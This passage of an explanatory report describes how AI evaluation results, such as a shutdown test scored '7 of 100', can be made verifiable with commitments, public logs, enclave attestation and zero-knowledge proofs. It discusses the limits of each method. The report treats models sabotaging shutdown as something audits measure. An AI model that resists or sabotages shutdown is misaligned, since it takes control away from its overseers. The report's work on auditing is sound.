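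The evaluator can also reveal some items and keep the rest secret. To do this, the evaluator builds a Merkle tree by hashing each item separately, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains, and publishes that final hash. With 100 shutdown scenarios, the evaluator needs at most seven extra hashes to show that a given scenario was in the original set. An outsider could pick five scenarios at random after that hash is published and check whether their instructions are fair.

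An append-only log is a public list in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without also changing every later one. If every commitment must go in the log, selective reporting becomes harder, because readers can ask about any result that was never revealed.

Neither tool shows that anyone ran the model, because a developer can invent a result of "0 of 100", commit to it and reveal it on schedule.

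### Hardware that signs what it ran

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave proves to outsiders what software it is running:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for that key.
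2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control.
3. The chip signs these hashes, together with a fresh random number from whoever requested the report. This prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of software they trust, and send their encrypted files only if the hashes match.

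The signed report, or attestation, identifies the software but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. A program that secretly copied the test items to the developer would get an equally valid signature. Both parties therefore need access to the source code, and someone they trust has to rebuild the program from it and confirm that its hash matches the one in the attestation.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran standard benchmarks this way. Their enclave hashes the model, test code and test data, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes to the overall score. They tried it on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave couldn't use a GPU, the kind of processor that normally runs large models, so it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Running the model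 in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the price of an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The compressed model also scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model, so a signed score for one version is a poor substitute for a score for the other.

GPUs with built-in enclaves remove most of this overhead, and Trask and colleagues put what remains at under 5 percent. In November 2026 they reported what they believe is the first test of one organisation's secret frontier-class model on another's secret benchmark. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, using AILuminate safety benchmark prompts that no model had processed before. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, decrypted and judged the outputs.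 A 2024 pilot with the UK institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

The new trial fell short of the full design in several ways. Google could not use open-source components for all the code that runs the model, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Outsiders can't exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this trial, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, so AVERI had to place considerable trust in the company it was hiding the prompts from.

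The largest models need many GPUs, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described GPU enclaves as limited to a single GPU. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to clusters of many machines.

Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several. Repeating a test on chips from two manufacturers would make a result harder to fake, but it would weaken secrecy, because a flaw in either chip could leak the model or the test.

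### A signed result of 7 in 100

Suppose a developer and an evaluator want to publish a shutdown result without showing each other their files. They could proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model file. The evaluator publishes a hash of 100 shutdown scenarios, the scoring program and the settings.
2. An enclave starts, and both parties check its attestation.
3. The enclave records in a public log that a run has begun.
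4. Both parties send their encrypted files. The enclave decrypts and hashes them, and stops if either hash differs from the published one.
5. The enclave runs each scenario once in a fresh sandbox, using random numbers that neither party chose.
6. It signs a statement containing both hashes, the hash of its own software and the result, "7 of 100". It adds the statement to the log and erases the files.

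The third step protects against a developer and a friendly evaluator repeating the test and publishing only the best batch. If the true sabotage rate is 7 percent, ten batches give them about a 54 percent chance of getting at least one with three or fewer sabotaged runs. That batch would have a valid signature, but the log would show ten starts.

| What an outsider now knows | What the outsider still has to trust |
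|---|---|
| Both parties fixed their files before the run | Enough people keep copies of the log to expose a changed entry |
| The agreed software gave those scenarios to that model | The chip makers protected their keys, and nobody has broken the enclave |
| The scoring program counted seven runs as sabotage | Someone competent has read the program |
| The tested model has a particular hash | The developer is truthful about which product uses that file |

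### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave an early demonstration for model evaluations:

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct.
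2. A setup program produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
3. The developer runs the model on the test in the usual way and saves the inputs and outputs.
4. For each output, the developer generates a proof that weights with the published hash produced it from the given input.
5. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. The developer can use a further proof to reveal only the total.

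The check is quick because the verifier doesn't repeat the calculation. In many of these systems, the equations become polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different polynomials agree at so few points that a wrong calculation will almost certainly fail the test.

Making a proof takes much longer than checking it. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had about 250,000 parameters. Each token took 2,781 seconds to prove and under three seconds to check, and proving it needed a 219-gigabyte key. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take 16 days on one machine.

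Later systems are far faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes zkLLM as the first system to handle a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Largest model | Reported proving speed | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters (language models only) | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
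| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The speeds aren't directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof takes up to 1,024 tokens of text as input but checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices, but its proofs would reveal secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

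Proving a model's output still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times the time a normal system takes to read the same text. *Beyond Training* (2026) concluded in September that this kind of overhead rules out commercial use at frontier scale. The overhead is a good reason not to prove every reply to a customer, but a test involves far fewer replies. At Sable's speed and price of 6.4 cents per proof, proving 100 replies of 4,096 tokens would take about 2.6 hours and cost $6.40.

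A more serious problem is that these systems prove the output of a copy of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. Developers normally serve models using floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and how the server groups requests. On ordinary text, Solberg found that Sable's copy of one model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. If the disagreements were independent, the two would match for 20 tokens in a row only about 5 percent of the time. Solberg also found that Sable's copies of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests, so the sabotage rates might well be similar. But the proof would cover the model customers use only if the developer served them the copy.

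Song tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen parts of the original calculation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k random checks will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. Song's default settings reliably catch a developer that falsifies half the work or more, such as by substituting a cheaper model, but they may accept a reply in which the developer has replaced just under half of the tokens. That could be acceptable to a customer worried about being overcharged, but it is far too lax for a shutdown test, where changing a single command can turn compliance into sabotage.

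*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that takes even less computation. The developer commits to the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals selected ones. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. But the developer also has to reveal some of the weights.

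### What a valid proof leaves open

All these methods can show that a calculation was run as described, but not that the test was worth running. If the prompt was ambiguous, a signed "7 of 100" is just as hard to interpret as an unsigned one. The proof is also valid even if the grader was wrong. South and colleagues accept that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

The tested model may also differ from the one customers use. Schnabl and colleagues would run the customer's model in an enclave too, and attach a signed statement to each reply showing that the model's hash matches the audited one. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the developer to prove which model produced particular replies. If the developer used another model for 5 percent of replies, 60 random challenges would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing the substitution.

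A matching hash means the weights are identical to those tested, so after even a trivial update the hashes no longer match. But a hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, so the developer would have to commit to that as well, as Song proposes.

### Agents with live tools

Tests with fixed question sets are the easiest to prove because the evaluator can commit to every input in advance, and each answer depends only on the question, the model, the settings and the random numbers. In an agent run, what the model reads next also depends on what its tools return. A proof can show that the model wrote a command after reading a web page, but not that the page was real. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' output from what the system proves.

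Self-contained agent tests avoid this problem. In a test like Palisade's, the maths problems, the shutdown script and the simulated computer are all files, so the evaluator could commit to them and run everything inside an enclave. Live internet access is much harder to include because enclave software has to restrict outgoing messages to keep the model and test secret, and an agent could leak the test items through web requests.

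Longer transcripts take longer to prove. The longest sequence Solberg reports proving was 16,384 tokens, which took 398 seconds. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. At Solberg's rate, a million tokens would take almost seven hours, and the real time would be longer because part of the calculation grows with the square of the text's length.

Outside services could sign their replies to the agent, which would let an evaluator prove what each service had sent. Every service the agent contacted would have to cooperate, including any that it attacked.
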